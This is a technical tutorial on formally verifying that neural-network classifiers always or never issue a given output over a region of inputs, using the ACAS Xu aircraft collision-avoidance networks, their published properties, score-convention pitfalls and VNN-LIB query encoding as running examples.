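# Proving That a Neural Network Always, or Never, Issues a Given Advisory over a Region of Inputs

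## Advisory networks and what a verifier decides about them

An advisory network is a neural network that scores several possible advisories and issues the one with the best score. The best-known examples are a set of small prototype networks that tell an unmanned aircraft whether to turn away from another aircraft, in which direction and how sharply. Engineers who want to rely on such a network usually have requirements about whole regions of situations. The network may have to issue a given advisory everywhere in a region, such as a hard right turn whenever an intruder is close and coming from the left. Or it may have to avoid an advisory throughout a region, such as never reporting that the way is clear when an intruder is dead ahead. Neural network verification is the field that tries to prove or refute that a network meets such a requirement over the whole region at once.

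Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved several requirements of both kinds on the aircraft networks, which were about ten times larger than any network earlier methods had handled. These networks are still a standard test, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list them among the benchmarks of the field's annual contest.

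### The collision-avoidance networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X is a family of systems intended to replace it. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also gives horizontal advisories, which are the ones the networks produce. The five horizontal advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

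To produce the turning rules, the designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choices made step by step under uncertainty, and computed in advance a table of scores for every advisory in each of millions of situations. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the raw table at hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 left 120 million situations with five scores each, which still filled more than 2 GB. They estimated that a version for older certified flight computers should stay below 120 MB. Even the thinned table would exceed the memory of some newer hardware. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, give 512 MB as the memory of the latest variants of one current flight management computer.

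Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate the table. One large network did so in 2.4 MB but took fifty times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Using 45 small networks instead, only one of which has to run for a given situation, removed the delay and kept the total size about the same.

Seven variables describe an encounter between the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) and another aircraft (the intruder). Two select the network, and the other five are its inputs. The ranges below are from *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023), which took them from the networks' training.

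| Variable | Values | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet | input |
| Angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −π to π radians | input |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | −π to π radians | input |
| Ownship's speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second | input |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second | input |
| Time to loss of vertical separation | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 seconds | selects the network |
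| Previous advisory | one of the five | selects the network |

The 45 networks cover every combination of nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Every second, the system selects the network for the current time and previous advisory. For example, if the last advisory was weak left and 5 seconds remain until the aircraft lose vertical separation, it runs the network labelled N<sub>2,3</sub> in the literature. Two aircraft flying at the same altitude have already lost vertical separation, so the time stays at zero and the system uses only five of the 45 networks. Sheikhi and Bak point out that selecting by previous advisory lets each network favour repeating the last command, which helps stop the system from switching back and forth near a boundary between two advisories.

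Each of the 45 networks has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units (300 in all) and five outputs, one score per advisory. In these networks, which Katz and colleagues verified and the competition still uses, the advisory with the **lowest** score is issued. This is easy to get wrong because most classifiers pick the highest score, as does a version with 45 units per layer that Julian and colleagues describe.

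These networks are an early prototype, not the system in service. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) describe the operational logic as a set of certified tables, five of them at 944 MB each. Work on the wider family continues, and AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* describes US government-contracted flights of an uncrewed-aircraft system built around ACAS X. Researchers still use the prototype networks because they are small, public and realistic.

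The networks are also imperfect copies. When Boniol and colleagues compared five of them with the certified tables, state by state, the networks matched the tables in 92 to 99% of the states where the table's advisory is clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70% of those where it is a turn. Some of that disagreement may be an artefact, since the certified tables use a different grid of situations from the table that Julian and colleagues describe. Even so, errors are to be expected in a network of this kind, and the practical problem is to locate them.

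### What testing can miss

The traditional way to find out is simulation. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification used 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Julian and colleagues later ran 10 million, with varied geometry and sensor noise. The final set of small networks led to slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, about 1.45 per 10,000 encounters against 1.47. But these rates cover only the encounters chosen for simulation, so, as Julian and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot establish that a particular mistake never happens.

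A table has finitely many entries, so a program can in principle check them all. But a network accepts any real numbers within its input ranges, so there are infinitely many untested inputs between any two tested ones. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a test verifies one specific input, not the whole set of admissible inputs.

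Suppose a tester checks a single network at 1.5 million points, spread evenly over its five inputs. That comes to about 17 values per input, which leaves gaps of nearly 3,800 feet between neighbouring test distances. A simulated encounter supplies many points, but this helps less than it seems to, because halving the gaps in five dimensions takes about 32 times as many points.

Whether a gap can hide anything depends on how the network behaves between the points, and here the hidden units matter. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer before by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and applies a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

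ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is active when its sum is positive, which passes through unchanged, and inactive when its sum is negative, which becomes zero. As long as no unit switches state, the scores change linearly with the inputs. When a unit switches, the slope can change abruptly. With 300 units there are up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of active and inactive units, although many never occur.

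Three units are enough to hide an error. Take a made-up network with one input x between 0 and 1, and let m(x) be the margin, the amount by which the right advisory beats its only rival:

m(x) = 1 − 30 × [ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.45) + ReLU(x − 0.5)]

A tester who tries x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets a margin of exactly 1 every time. But the network issues the wrong advisory between about x = 0.433 and x = 0.467, and at x = 0.45 the margin is −0.5. The eleven test results don't reveal this error. Finer testing would find this interval but could still miss narrower ones.

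### Boxes

To prove something about all the inputs in a region, one first has to describe the region exactly. The usual choice is a box, which gives each input its own lower and upper limit. (Mathematicians call it a hyperrectangle.) One of the boxes that Katz and colleagues used describes a nearby intruder approaching from the left:

- distance from 250 to 400 feet
- angle to the intruder from 0.2 to 0.4 radians, or roughly 11 to 23 degrees to the left
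- intruder's relative heading from −π to −π + 0.005 radians, which means almost exactly opposite to the ownship's
- ownship's speed from 100 to 400 feet per second
- intruder's speed from 0 to 400 feet per second

The box contains every combination of values within these limits. It applies to one network, used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and there are zero seconds until loss of vertical separation. A proof about that network does not apply to the other 44.

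Boxes are simple to compute with, but they describe some traffic conditions poorly. "Anywhere except ahead" takes two boxes, one on each side. "The intruder is slower than the ownship" cannot be expressed as a finite number of boxes, because it relates two inputs and a box limits each input separately. Boniol and colleagues use a condition of this sort to argue for their method, which works on the finite tables. Some network verifiers also accept other regions with flat sides, including those defined by a speed comparison, but boxes remain the standard case.

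### The search for a counterexample

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region and a required property of the outputs, and tries to decide whether the property holds throughout the region. It works by turning the question round. Write f for the network, X for the region and P for the property. The claim to prove is that P(f(x)) is true for every x in X. The verifier instead asks:

Is there an x in X for which P(f(x)) is false?

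Such an x is a counterexample. If one exists, the property fails; if none exists, the property holds.

The answers SAT and UNSAT take their names from logic, where a set of conditions is satisfiable if something meets all of them. Here the conditions describe a counterexample, so SAT means that one exists and the property fails, while UNSAT means that none exists and the property holds. Newcomers often reverse the two because "satisfied" sounds like good news. In the competition's files, according to Ladner and colleagues, a specification likewise defines the counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing can meet the specification.

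A SAT answer is easier for an outsider to check than an UNSAT answer. It normally comes with an input that violates the property, and anyone can run the network on that input and look at the scores. An UNSAT answer is a claim about infinitely many inputs, which no single input can confirm, so confidence in it depends on the method and on the program that carried it out.

A verifier often gives no answer. It may time out, and some tools also stop early and report "unknown". Neither outcome is evidence for or against the property. In the 2026 competition, each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries had a limit of 116 seconds, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. The scoring reflected what users of a verifier care about, giving 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, 0 for a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer.

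Katz and colleagues proved that deciding such queries for ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, so verifiers can be expected to time out on some queries. A good verifier can still answer many practical queries quickly.

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, so an UNSAT answer from a sound verifier can be trusted. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2020) treat soundness as the common requirement for the methods they survey and note that some give up completeness for speed.

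SuperSimple, a deliberately basic 2026 entrant, is sound but incomplete. It first searches for a counterexample, then computes limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed anywhere in the region. If those limits rule out a violation, it reports UNSAT. If they are too loose to do so, it reports "unknown", even when the property is true. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, estimates the range of each output from sampled inputs and an optimisation search, and can report UNSAT when that range leaves no room for a violation. This UNSAT amounts to passing a very thorough test, but it is unsound because the true range may be wider than the estimate, a limitation noted in the tool's own description.

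Katz and colleagues proved on paper that their method, Reluplex, is sound and complete when it calculates with exact numbers. Completeness guarantees that Reluplex would eventually return an answer, but not how soon, and it timed out on some of the ACAS Xu queries.

### Where the word "consistency" comes from

Requirements of the kind described at the beginning are sometimes called consistency requirements, a usage that goes back to the Reluplex paper. Katz and colleagues show a map of a head-on encounter, seen from above, in which the colour of each point marks the advisory that the system would issue if the intruder were there. The advisories should be consistent within each large patch of colour, but the map comes from a finite set of samples, and there could be a wrong advisory between them. Katz and colleagues therefore aimed, among other things, to show that alerting regions "are uniform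 and do not contain inconsistent alerts". They describe six of the ten properties they checked as tests for consistent behaviour in a specific input region.

Consistency has never had a fixed meaning, though. The same paper also calls a network inconsistent with the lookup table when the two disagree. For Julian and colleagues, consistency is a relation between successive advisories, which is why the seven variables include the previous advisory. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses the word to mean agreement with basic facts about the world: a network that recognises objects should not report that A is on B, B is on C and C is on A. It puts the aircraft example under "safety" instead. Authors who work on other classifiers use the word in other ways.

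The six properties of Katz and colleagues include two different kinds of requirement. One property requires a network to advise strong right throughout the box of inputs with the intruder on the left. Another requires a network never to advise a strong turn, in either direction, when the vertical separation is large, but allows the advisory to vary among the other three from one point to the next.

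## Always this advisory, or never that one: the two requirements defined

The strong-right requirement specifies what the network must do throughout its box, while the ban on strong turns only rules out some advisories. The simplest requirements of these two kinds are the always-property and the never-property. An always-property names one output that must win alone at every point of a region. A never-property names one output that must not be among the winners at any point. The two are almost exact opposites at a single input but not over a region, because different outputs can beat the one named in a never-property at different points.

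### Margins and definitions

Write s<sub>c</sub>(x) for the score that a network gives output c at input x. The margin of c over another output j, written m<sub>c,j</sub>(x), is the amount by which c beats j there:

- if the lowest score wins, as in ACAS Xu, m<sub>c,j</sub>(x) = s<sub>j</sub>(x) − s<sub>c</sub>(x)
- if the highest score wins, m<sub>c,j</sub>(x) = s<sub>c</sub>(x) − s<sub>j</sub>(x)

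A positive margin means that c beats j, a negative margin means that j beats c, and zero means a tie. Swapping the two outputs flips the sign. For example, if an ACAS Xu network scores clear of conflict at 12 and weak left at 15, the margin of clear of conflict over weak left is 3, and the reverse margin is −3. Definitions written with margins work for both kinds of network.

For a region X, the two requirements are:

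Always c: for every x in X and every rival j, m<sub>c,j</sub>(x) > 0.

Never c: for every x in X there is some rival j with m<sub>j,c</sub>(x) > 0.

"Always strong right" requires strong right to beat all four other advisories at every point of the box. "Never clear of conflict" requires only that one of the four turns beat clear of conflict at each point, and it doesn't matter which one. A tie for first place breaks both properties, because c then fails to win alone but is still among the winners. (Not all tools treat ties this way.)

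Both properties depend on w<sub>c</sub>(x), the smallest of c's margins at x, which is its margin over the rival with the best score there. Always c means that w<sub>c</sub> is positive throughout X, and never c means that it is negative throughout X. If w<sub>c</sub> is positive at some points and negative at others, neither property holds.

### The rival may change from point to point

The definition of a never-property runs "for every x there is some rival j". Turning the order round gives "there is some rival j such that, for every x, j beats c". This second version is stricter, because a single rival has to beat c across the whole region. A small network with three outputs shows the difference. Its one input x runs from −1 to 1, and the highest score wins:

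L = 2 ReLU(−x)

R = 2 ReLU(x)

C = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.2

L grows as x moves left from zero, R grows as x moves right, and C equals the distance from zero minus 0.2.

| x | L | R | C | Winner | L minus C | R minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | L | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | L | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | L | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | L and R tie | 0.2 | 0.2 |
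| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | R | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | R | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | R | −0.8 | 1.2 |

C is never the largest value, at these seven points or between them. The average of L and R is the distance of x from zero, which is always 0.2 more than C. The larger of L and R is at least their average, so it exceeds C by at least 0.2 at every x.

But neither L nor R beats C everywhere. C beats L when x is above 0.2, and it beats R when x is below −0.2. Trying to prove "never C" by showing that L always beats C would therefore fail at x = 1, and using R instead would fail at x = −1. Neither input is a counterexample to "never C", because C doesn't win at either of them.

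The same thing could happen in a collision-avoidance network. When an intruder is almost straight ahead, a left turn might beat "clear of conflict" if the intruder is slightly to the right, and a right turn might beat it if the intruder is slightly to the left.

Some specifications deliberately compare the forbidden advisory with one fixed rival. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) includes a property for the ACAS Xu networks, where lower scores are better, that requires strong right to score lower than clear of conflict throughout an input region. Any network that meets this property never issues clear of conflict in that region. But a network could fail it and still never issue clear of conflict, if another turn advisory scored lower than clear of conflict wherever strong right did not.

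An always-property can be proved one rival at a time, because "for every x and every rival j" means the same as "for every rival j and every x". One can prove that c beats the first rival everywhere, then the second, and so on. A never-property can't be split by rival in this way, but it can be split by region. In the example, L beats C on the whole left half and R beats C on the whole right half.

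### What each requirement implies

An always-property is equivalent to a set of never-properties. Always c holds exactly when never j holds for every other output j.

A network always advises c over a region exactly when it never advises anything else there. If it always advises c, then c scores strictly better than every other output at every point, so no other output has the best score anywhere. Conversely, if no other output has the best score anywhere, even in a tie, then c must have it alone at every point, because one of finitely many outputs always has the best score. To prove that a network always advises strong right in a box, it is therefore enough to prove that it never advises any of the other four.

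If a network has only two outputs, a and b, as a yes-or-no classifier does, "always a" is the same requirement as "never b", because each output has only one rival. In a larger network, merging all the other outputs into one turns a never-requirement into an always-requirement. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, merges the four turns into a single output, "any class other than Clear-of-Conflict", whose score is the best of the four, so that "never Clear-of-Conflict" becomes "always other".

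Neither the merged output nor the never-property shows which turn the network advises. Proving that a network never issues clear of conflict leaves the other four advisories possible. The network could issue strong left at one point and strong right at the next, or advise turning towards the intruder throughout the box, and still satisfy the requirement.

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, see this freedom as a reason to use such requirements, because engineers often want to forbid unsafe actions without prescribing what a controller does in every situation. In their example, an intruder is dangerously close and the requirement is "do not advise clear of conflict", which is equivalent to "advise weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right". This makes sense when several turns would be acceptable. If only one direction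 is safe, the requirement is too weak, and the specification must also rule out turns in the other direction.

The failure of one requirement also doesn't prove the other. Never c fails if c wins or ties for first place at at least one input, but always c requires c to win alone at every input. Always c fails if there is at least one input where c doesn't win alone, but c may still win at other inputs. In the three-output example, both requirements fail for L, never L because L wins at x = −1 and always L because R wins at x = 1.

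A region with at least one point can satisfy "always c", "never c", or neither, but not both. Usually neither holds if the region crosses a boundary between advisories. At a single input, exactly one of the two holds unless c ties for first place. That may be why people mistakenly treat "not never" as "always" when they move from one input to a whole region.

### Allowed sets

Many requirements lie between naming one winner and excluding one loser. They are easiest to state with an allowed set, A, which contains the outputs that may win in the region. The requirement is that every winner belong to A at every point. In margins:

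for every x in X and every output j outside A, there is some output a in A with m<sub>a,j</sub>(x) > 0.

If A contains only c, there is just one choice for a, and the formula becomes the definition of always c. If A contains every advisory except c, there is just one choice for j, and the formula becomes the definition of never c.

Five advisories give 30 possible allowed sets, leaving out the empty set and the set of all five. Five of the 30 are always-properties, another five are never-properties, and the remaining 20 lie in between. Two of these middle cases are among the ten properties that Katz and colleagues defined for the ACAS Xu networks. Eight of the ten have an allowed set:

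| Property | Situation | Allowed set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | intruder straight ahead and flying towards the ownship | all except clear of conflict |
| 4 | intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but more slowly | all except clear of conflict |
| 5 | intruder near and approaching from the left | strong right |
| 6 | intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead | clear of conflict |
| 7 | 100 seconds to loss of vertical separation, previous advisory clear of conflict | clear of conflict, weak left, weak right |
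| 8 | 100 seconds to loss of vertical separation, previous advisory weak left, intruder behind and to the right | clear of conflict, weak left |
| 9 | intruder fairly near and ahead to the right, previous advisory weak right | strong left |
| 10 | intruder at least 36,000 feet away and not ahead, previous advisory strong left | clear of conflict |

Property 7 bans strong turns over the full range of all five inputs. Property 8 allows the network only to repeat its previous advisory, weak left, or to drop it. MathWorks groups the properties in much the same way, calling 5, 6, 9 and 10 robustness requirements and describing 3, 4, 7 and 8 as similar requirements with more than one permitted class.

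The other two properties don't fit the pattern. Property 1 requires the score of clear of conflict to be at most 1,500, regardless of the other scores. Property 2 concerns which advisory comes last rather than first, and leads to a common mistake described below.

A requirement with an allowed set is equivalent to a combination of never-properties, one for each output outside the set. Property 7 combines two, never strong left and never strong right. Property 8 combines three, which leaves clear of conflict and weak left as the allowed advisories. The advisory may vary between these two from point to point, so property 8 is weaker than "always clear of conflict or always weak left", which requires a single advisory over the entire box.

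Enlarging the allowed set weakens the requirement. If a network always advises clear of conflict in some box, it also meets a requirement to advise clear of conflict or weak left there. When two requirements apply to the same network and region, the winning advisory must always belong to both allowed sets. If the sets share no advisory, no network can meet both requirements. Two boxes written for different purposes may overlap, so their requirements are worth checking for compatibility before verification starts.

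Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, a method for correcting networks that violate their requirements, use a general format into which allowed sets fit. They write a requirement on the outputs as groups of comparisons. Within each group at least one comparison has to be true ("or"), and every group has to pass ("and"). The two basic requirements are opposite extremes of this format. For five advisories:

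- an always-property has four groups of one comparison each
- a never-property has one group of four
- property 7 has two groups of three
- property 8 has three groups of two

They then reduce the requirement to a single number at each input by taking the largest value within each group and the smallest across the groups. For an allowed set, that number is the margin of the best allowed output over the best forbidden one, so it is negative wherever a forbidden output beats every allowed one. For either kind of requirement, the search for a counterexample becomes a search for the lowest value of one function.

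### Requirements around a single input

Much of the verification literature is about robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input must not change the network's decision. Robustness requirements are special cases of the two definitions in which the region surrounds a single input.

Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at a point x<sub>0</sub> if it assigns the same label to every input within distance δ of x<sub>0</sub>. They measure distance by the largest change in any single coordinate, so the region is a box that extends δ on either side of x<sub>0</sub> in each coordinate. If the network assigns label c at x<sub>0</sub>, local robustness there means that it always assigns c over that box.

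Here c is the advisory the network gives at x<sub>0</sub>, whereas an engineer chose strong right for property 5. A network that gives the wrong advisory at x<sub>0</sub>, and the same wrong advisory all around it, therefore counts as locally robust. Flinkow and colleagues define classification robustness, which uses the correct label as c, so a network that is wrong at x<sub>0</sub> fails it.

Both requirements differ from standard robustness, which limits how far the output scores may move when the input changes slightly. Standard robustness doesn't restrict which advisory wins. A tiny movement in the scores can change the winner if two advisories are nearly tied, while a large one may not if one advisory is far ahead. Still, a limit on score movement can sometimes prove that one advisory always wins. If no score moves by more than d from its value at the centre anywhere in the box, the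 margin between any two scores changes by at most 2d, so an output that leads every rival by more than 2d at the centre must win throughout the box.

A box of equal width in every direction suits images, because all pixels have the same scale. It suits aircraft less well, because the same numerical change means very different things in feet and in radians. Flinkow and colleagues point out that the inputs of controllers have physical meanings, and that requirements for controllers usually set separate limits for each input, as the ACAS Xu properties do.

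Sometimes the aim is just to show that a network issues the same advisory throughout a region, whichever advisory that is. This requires a single output that wins alone at every x in the region. It is not enough that some output wins at each x, which is true of every network, because the winner may differ from point to point. To check the requirement, one can run the network at any point of the region, call the winner c, and try to prove "always c". No other output could win alone throughout the region, since c wins at that point.

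Robustness everywhere would require any two inputs within some small distance of each other to get the same label. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) notes that this requirement fails at legitimate boundaries between labels. It can hold over a whole box only if the network gives every input in the box the same label, because a chain of short steps connects any two points in a box.

Gopinath and colleagues also introduce targeted robustness, a never-property that requires the network not to assign a given target label to any input in a given region. When the region is a box around x<sub>0</sub>, this means that no small change to x<sub>0</sub> can make the network output the target label.

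Their example is a car's vision system that labels traffic lights as red, yellow or green. Mistaking a green light for a red one may be unacceptable, while mistaking it for yellow may be tolerable. The requirement around an image of a green light is then "never red", which allows green and yellow. Adding "never yellow" would make the requirement "always green". More generally, Gopinath and colleagues use the fact that a network labels a whole region correctly if the region is safe against every incorrect label.

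The check that they run on each target is stricter than their definition, however, because it compares the target's score only with that of the region's expected label. If the target's score never reaches the expected label's, the target never wins and the proof is valid. If it does, a third label may still beat the target at that input, as they acknowledge. The stricter check matters when the aim is to rule out a single target, but not when it is to prove full robustness, which requires the expected label to beat every other label anyway.

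### When "maximal" means worst

Property 2 of the ACAS Xu set applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (more than ten miles) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The property requires that the score for clear of conflict "is not the maximal score".

The ACAS Xu networks issue the advisory with the lowest score, so property 2, which requires that the score for clear of conflict not be maximal, only forbids the network from ranking that advisory last. The network could still issue clear of conflict, whereas the same requirement would rule it out in an ordinary classifier, where the highest score wins.

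Property 2 requires that at every x, clear of conflict (c) beat some rival j, meaning that the margin m<sub>c,j</sub>(x) is positive. The requirement for never c differs only in swapping c and j, so that some rival must beat c. Flinkow and colleagues correctly write property 2 as four comparisons joined by "or", one for each turn that clear of conflict might beat.

Properties 3 and 4 are the ones that do forbid clear of conflict. They apply when an intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and almost straight ahead, and they require that the score for clear of conflict not be minimal. Three made-up sets of scores show how the two requirements come apart:

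| Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right | Advisory issued | Not ranked last (as in property 2) | Not issued (as in properties 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | clear of conflict | met | violated |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | weak left | met | met |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | weak left | violated | met |

Property 2, in the second row, is a weak requirement. The network may tell the aircraft to turn away from a slow intruder ten miles off, provided that it gives at least one other advisory a higher score than clear of conflict. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* states a stronger requirement as property 12. In the same situation, clear of conflict must have the lowest score, which makes it the advisory issued.

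Which advisory comes last may matter even though the aircraft receives only the first. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) reports that the designers trained the networks to reproduce all the scores, not just the best action, because the scores go into a Kalman filter, a method for handling uncertain sensor measurements. A badly wrong score for a losing advisory could therefore still have an effect.

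The same paper adds to the potential for confusion, since it describes the system as suggesting "the action with the maximal score". It experiments on related networks, called HorizontalCAS, and under that convention "never maximal" would indeed mean "never issued". MathWorks changes the convention for a practical reason. Its software expects the highest score to win, so it multiplies all the ACAS Xu scores by −1 and rewrites the properties to match. The same phrase then refers to different requirements in different documents:

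| Requirement on clear of conflict | Katz and colleagues (lowest score wins) | MathWorks (highest score wins) |
|---|---|---|
| never ranked last (property 2) | not the maximal score | not the minimum score |
| never issued (properties 3 and 4) | not the minimal score | not the maximum score |

Copying the words of a property without its score convention can thus reverse its meaning. Some papers keep the two together or restate the original wording correctly. For instance, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) describes property 2 as requiring that the score of clear of conflict never be maximal.

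Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) misstate property 2 in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, which computes guaranteed limits on the probability that a network meets a requirement when its inputs vary at random. They write that property 2 "requires the network not to output 'COC' as the optimal action", where COC stands for clear of conflict, and they class an output as unsafe when COC has the minimal score. They correctly treat the lowest score as the best, but the requirement they describe is the output requirement of properties 3 and 4.

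Their results suggest that the mistake may be confined to the description. All nine networks they tested had a probability of at least 0.91 of meeting the requirement. For N<sub>1,6</sub>, which the system uses when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and 40 seconds remain until loss of vertical separation, the probability was between 0.985 and 1. If they drew their inputs from around the situation in property 2, the description would imply that this network almost always orders a turn because of a very slow aircraft more than ten miles away. It is much more plausible that the network rarely ranks clear of conflict last, which is what the original property 2 requires. But a new test written from the description alone would penalise the network for correctly reporting that no turn is needed.

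## Turning each requirement into a query and deciding it exactly

A verifier searches for counterexamples, so its user first has to negate the requirement. Because negation swaps "every" and "some", always-properties and never-properties lead to differently structured searches.

### Negating the requirements

Always c fails if a single rival beats or ties c at a single point of the region X:

Counterexample to always c: an x in X with m<sub>j,c</sub>(x) ≥ 0 for some rival j.

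Never c fails if c beats or ties all of its rivals at a single point:

Counterexample to never c: an x in X with m<sub>c,j</sub>(x) ≥ 0 for every rival j.

Exact solvers work most directly on a list of linear inequalities that must all hold at the same input. A query here is such a list together with the region. A counterexample to "always strong right" can arise in four ways, one for each rival advisory, so the search takes four queries with one inequality each. A counterexample to "never clear of conflict" must satisfy four inequalities at once, so the search takes a single query containing all four.

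The same reasoning covers any allowed set A. With k outputs, of which |A| are allowed, a counterexample is a point where some forbidden output beats or ties every member of A. That gives k − |A| queries, one for each forbidden output, with |A| inequalities each. Each query is the negation of one group of comparisons in the format of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues. For the five advisories:

| Requirement | Allowed outputs | Queries | Inequalities per query |
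|---|---|---|---|
| always c | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| property 8 (clear of conflict or weak left) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| property 7 (no strong turn) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| never c | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Each of the two queries for property 7 compares one strong turn with the three allowed advisories, but not with the other strong turn. That comparison is unnecessary because, if strong left beats or ties all three allowed advisories, a forbidden advisory is among the winners even if strong right scores better than strong left.

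A requirement holds if all of its queries are UNSAT, and a single SAT result refutes it. If the region consists of several boxes, the number of queries is multiplied by the number of boxes. Property 6, for example, covers two boxes and needs eight queries. For an image classifier with 1,000 labels, an always-property needs 999 queries with one inequality each, while a never-property needs one query with 999 inequalities. The always-property doesn't necessarily take longer to decide, because many of its queries may be easy.

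### The same queries in VNN-LIB

Most verifiers read their queries in a common language, VNN-LIB, and read the network from a separate file in ONNX, a format for exchanging trained models. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the early version of VNN-LIB, which borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, an older language for logic solvers. The operator comes first, so (<= a b) means a ≤ b.

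In the annual competition, each file describes a counterexample as an "or" over "ands": a list of alternatives, each of which is a list of conditions that must all be true. Suppose that Y[0,0] to Y[0,4] are the five scores, in the order in which MathWorks lists the advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. The lowest score wins. The output part of property 3, which forbids clear of conflict, can then be written as:

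```
(assert (and
  (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1])
  (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,2])
  (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,3])
  (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,4])))
```

For property 5, which demands strong right, it becomes:

```
(assert (or
  (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,4])
  (<= Y[0,1] Y[0,4])
  (<= Y[0,2] Y[0,4])
  (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,4])))
```

Property 7 needs both levels, with one "and" for each strong turn:

```
(assert (or
  (and (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,0]) (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,1]) (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,2]))
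  (and (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,0]) (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,1]) (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,2]))))
```

Confusing "or" with "and" produces a valid file for a different requirement. If the file for property 5 used "and" instead of "or", it would describe inputs at which strong right has the worst score, so an UNSAT answer would prove only that the network never ranks strong right last. Swapping "and" for "or" in the file for property 3 would make the answer UNSAT only if clear of conflict came last everywhere.

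It is also easy to write the requirement itself by mistake, instead of its negation. Demarchi and colleagues describe the output conditions as "safe zone(s)" that the outputs must not leave. In their example, a car's cruise-control network must keep its suggested acceleration between −3 and 1. A competition tool given that condition would search for an input that produces an acceptable acceleration, find one almost at once and report SAT, which in the competition means that the property is violated.

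Version 2.0 of the language removes this ambiguity. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced it in December 2025, and the 2026 competition was the first to use it. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a query is the question of whether some input makes all the assertions true. Users still have to negate the requirement themselves.

Roy and colleagues list four defects of version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants. It could describe only one network with one input array and one output array. It also lacked number types and a precise definition of what a query meant. A version 2.0 file starts with a version number and a declaration of each network, including the type and shape of its inputs and outputs. If the type is floating-point, the query is about the network as a computer runs it, with rounding.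 The type "real" lets the solver treat the network as an exact mathematical function, but the answer may be wrong for the network run with rounding.

A file can now also refer to several copies of a network. Checking robustness everywhere requires two copies because it compares the labels of two nearby inputs. Under version 1.0, users first had to merge the copies into one larger network, which prevented solvers from reusing results about one copy for the other.

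Always-queries and never-queries keep the same "or" and "and" structure. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the competition's regular track came with a version 2.0 file in 2026. The tools could handle most of these files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something unsupported.

### Adding a layer to the network

Some verifiers check a simpler condition, that one number stays nonnegative over the whole region. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) poses the verification problem as showing that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region, for instance by finding the minimum of f.

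Wong (2022) writes every property in the university lecture notes *Verification* as a requirement that a fixed weighted sum of the outputs is never negative. This suits always-properties because the margin of c over one rival is a weighted sum, with weights of 1 and −1, so each rival gives one such requirement (apart from ties).

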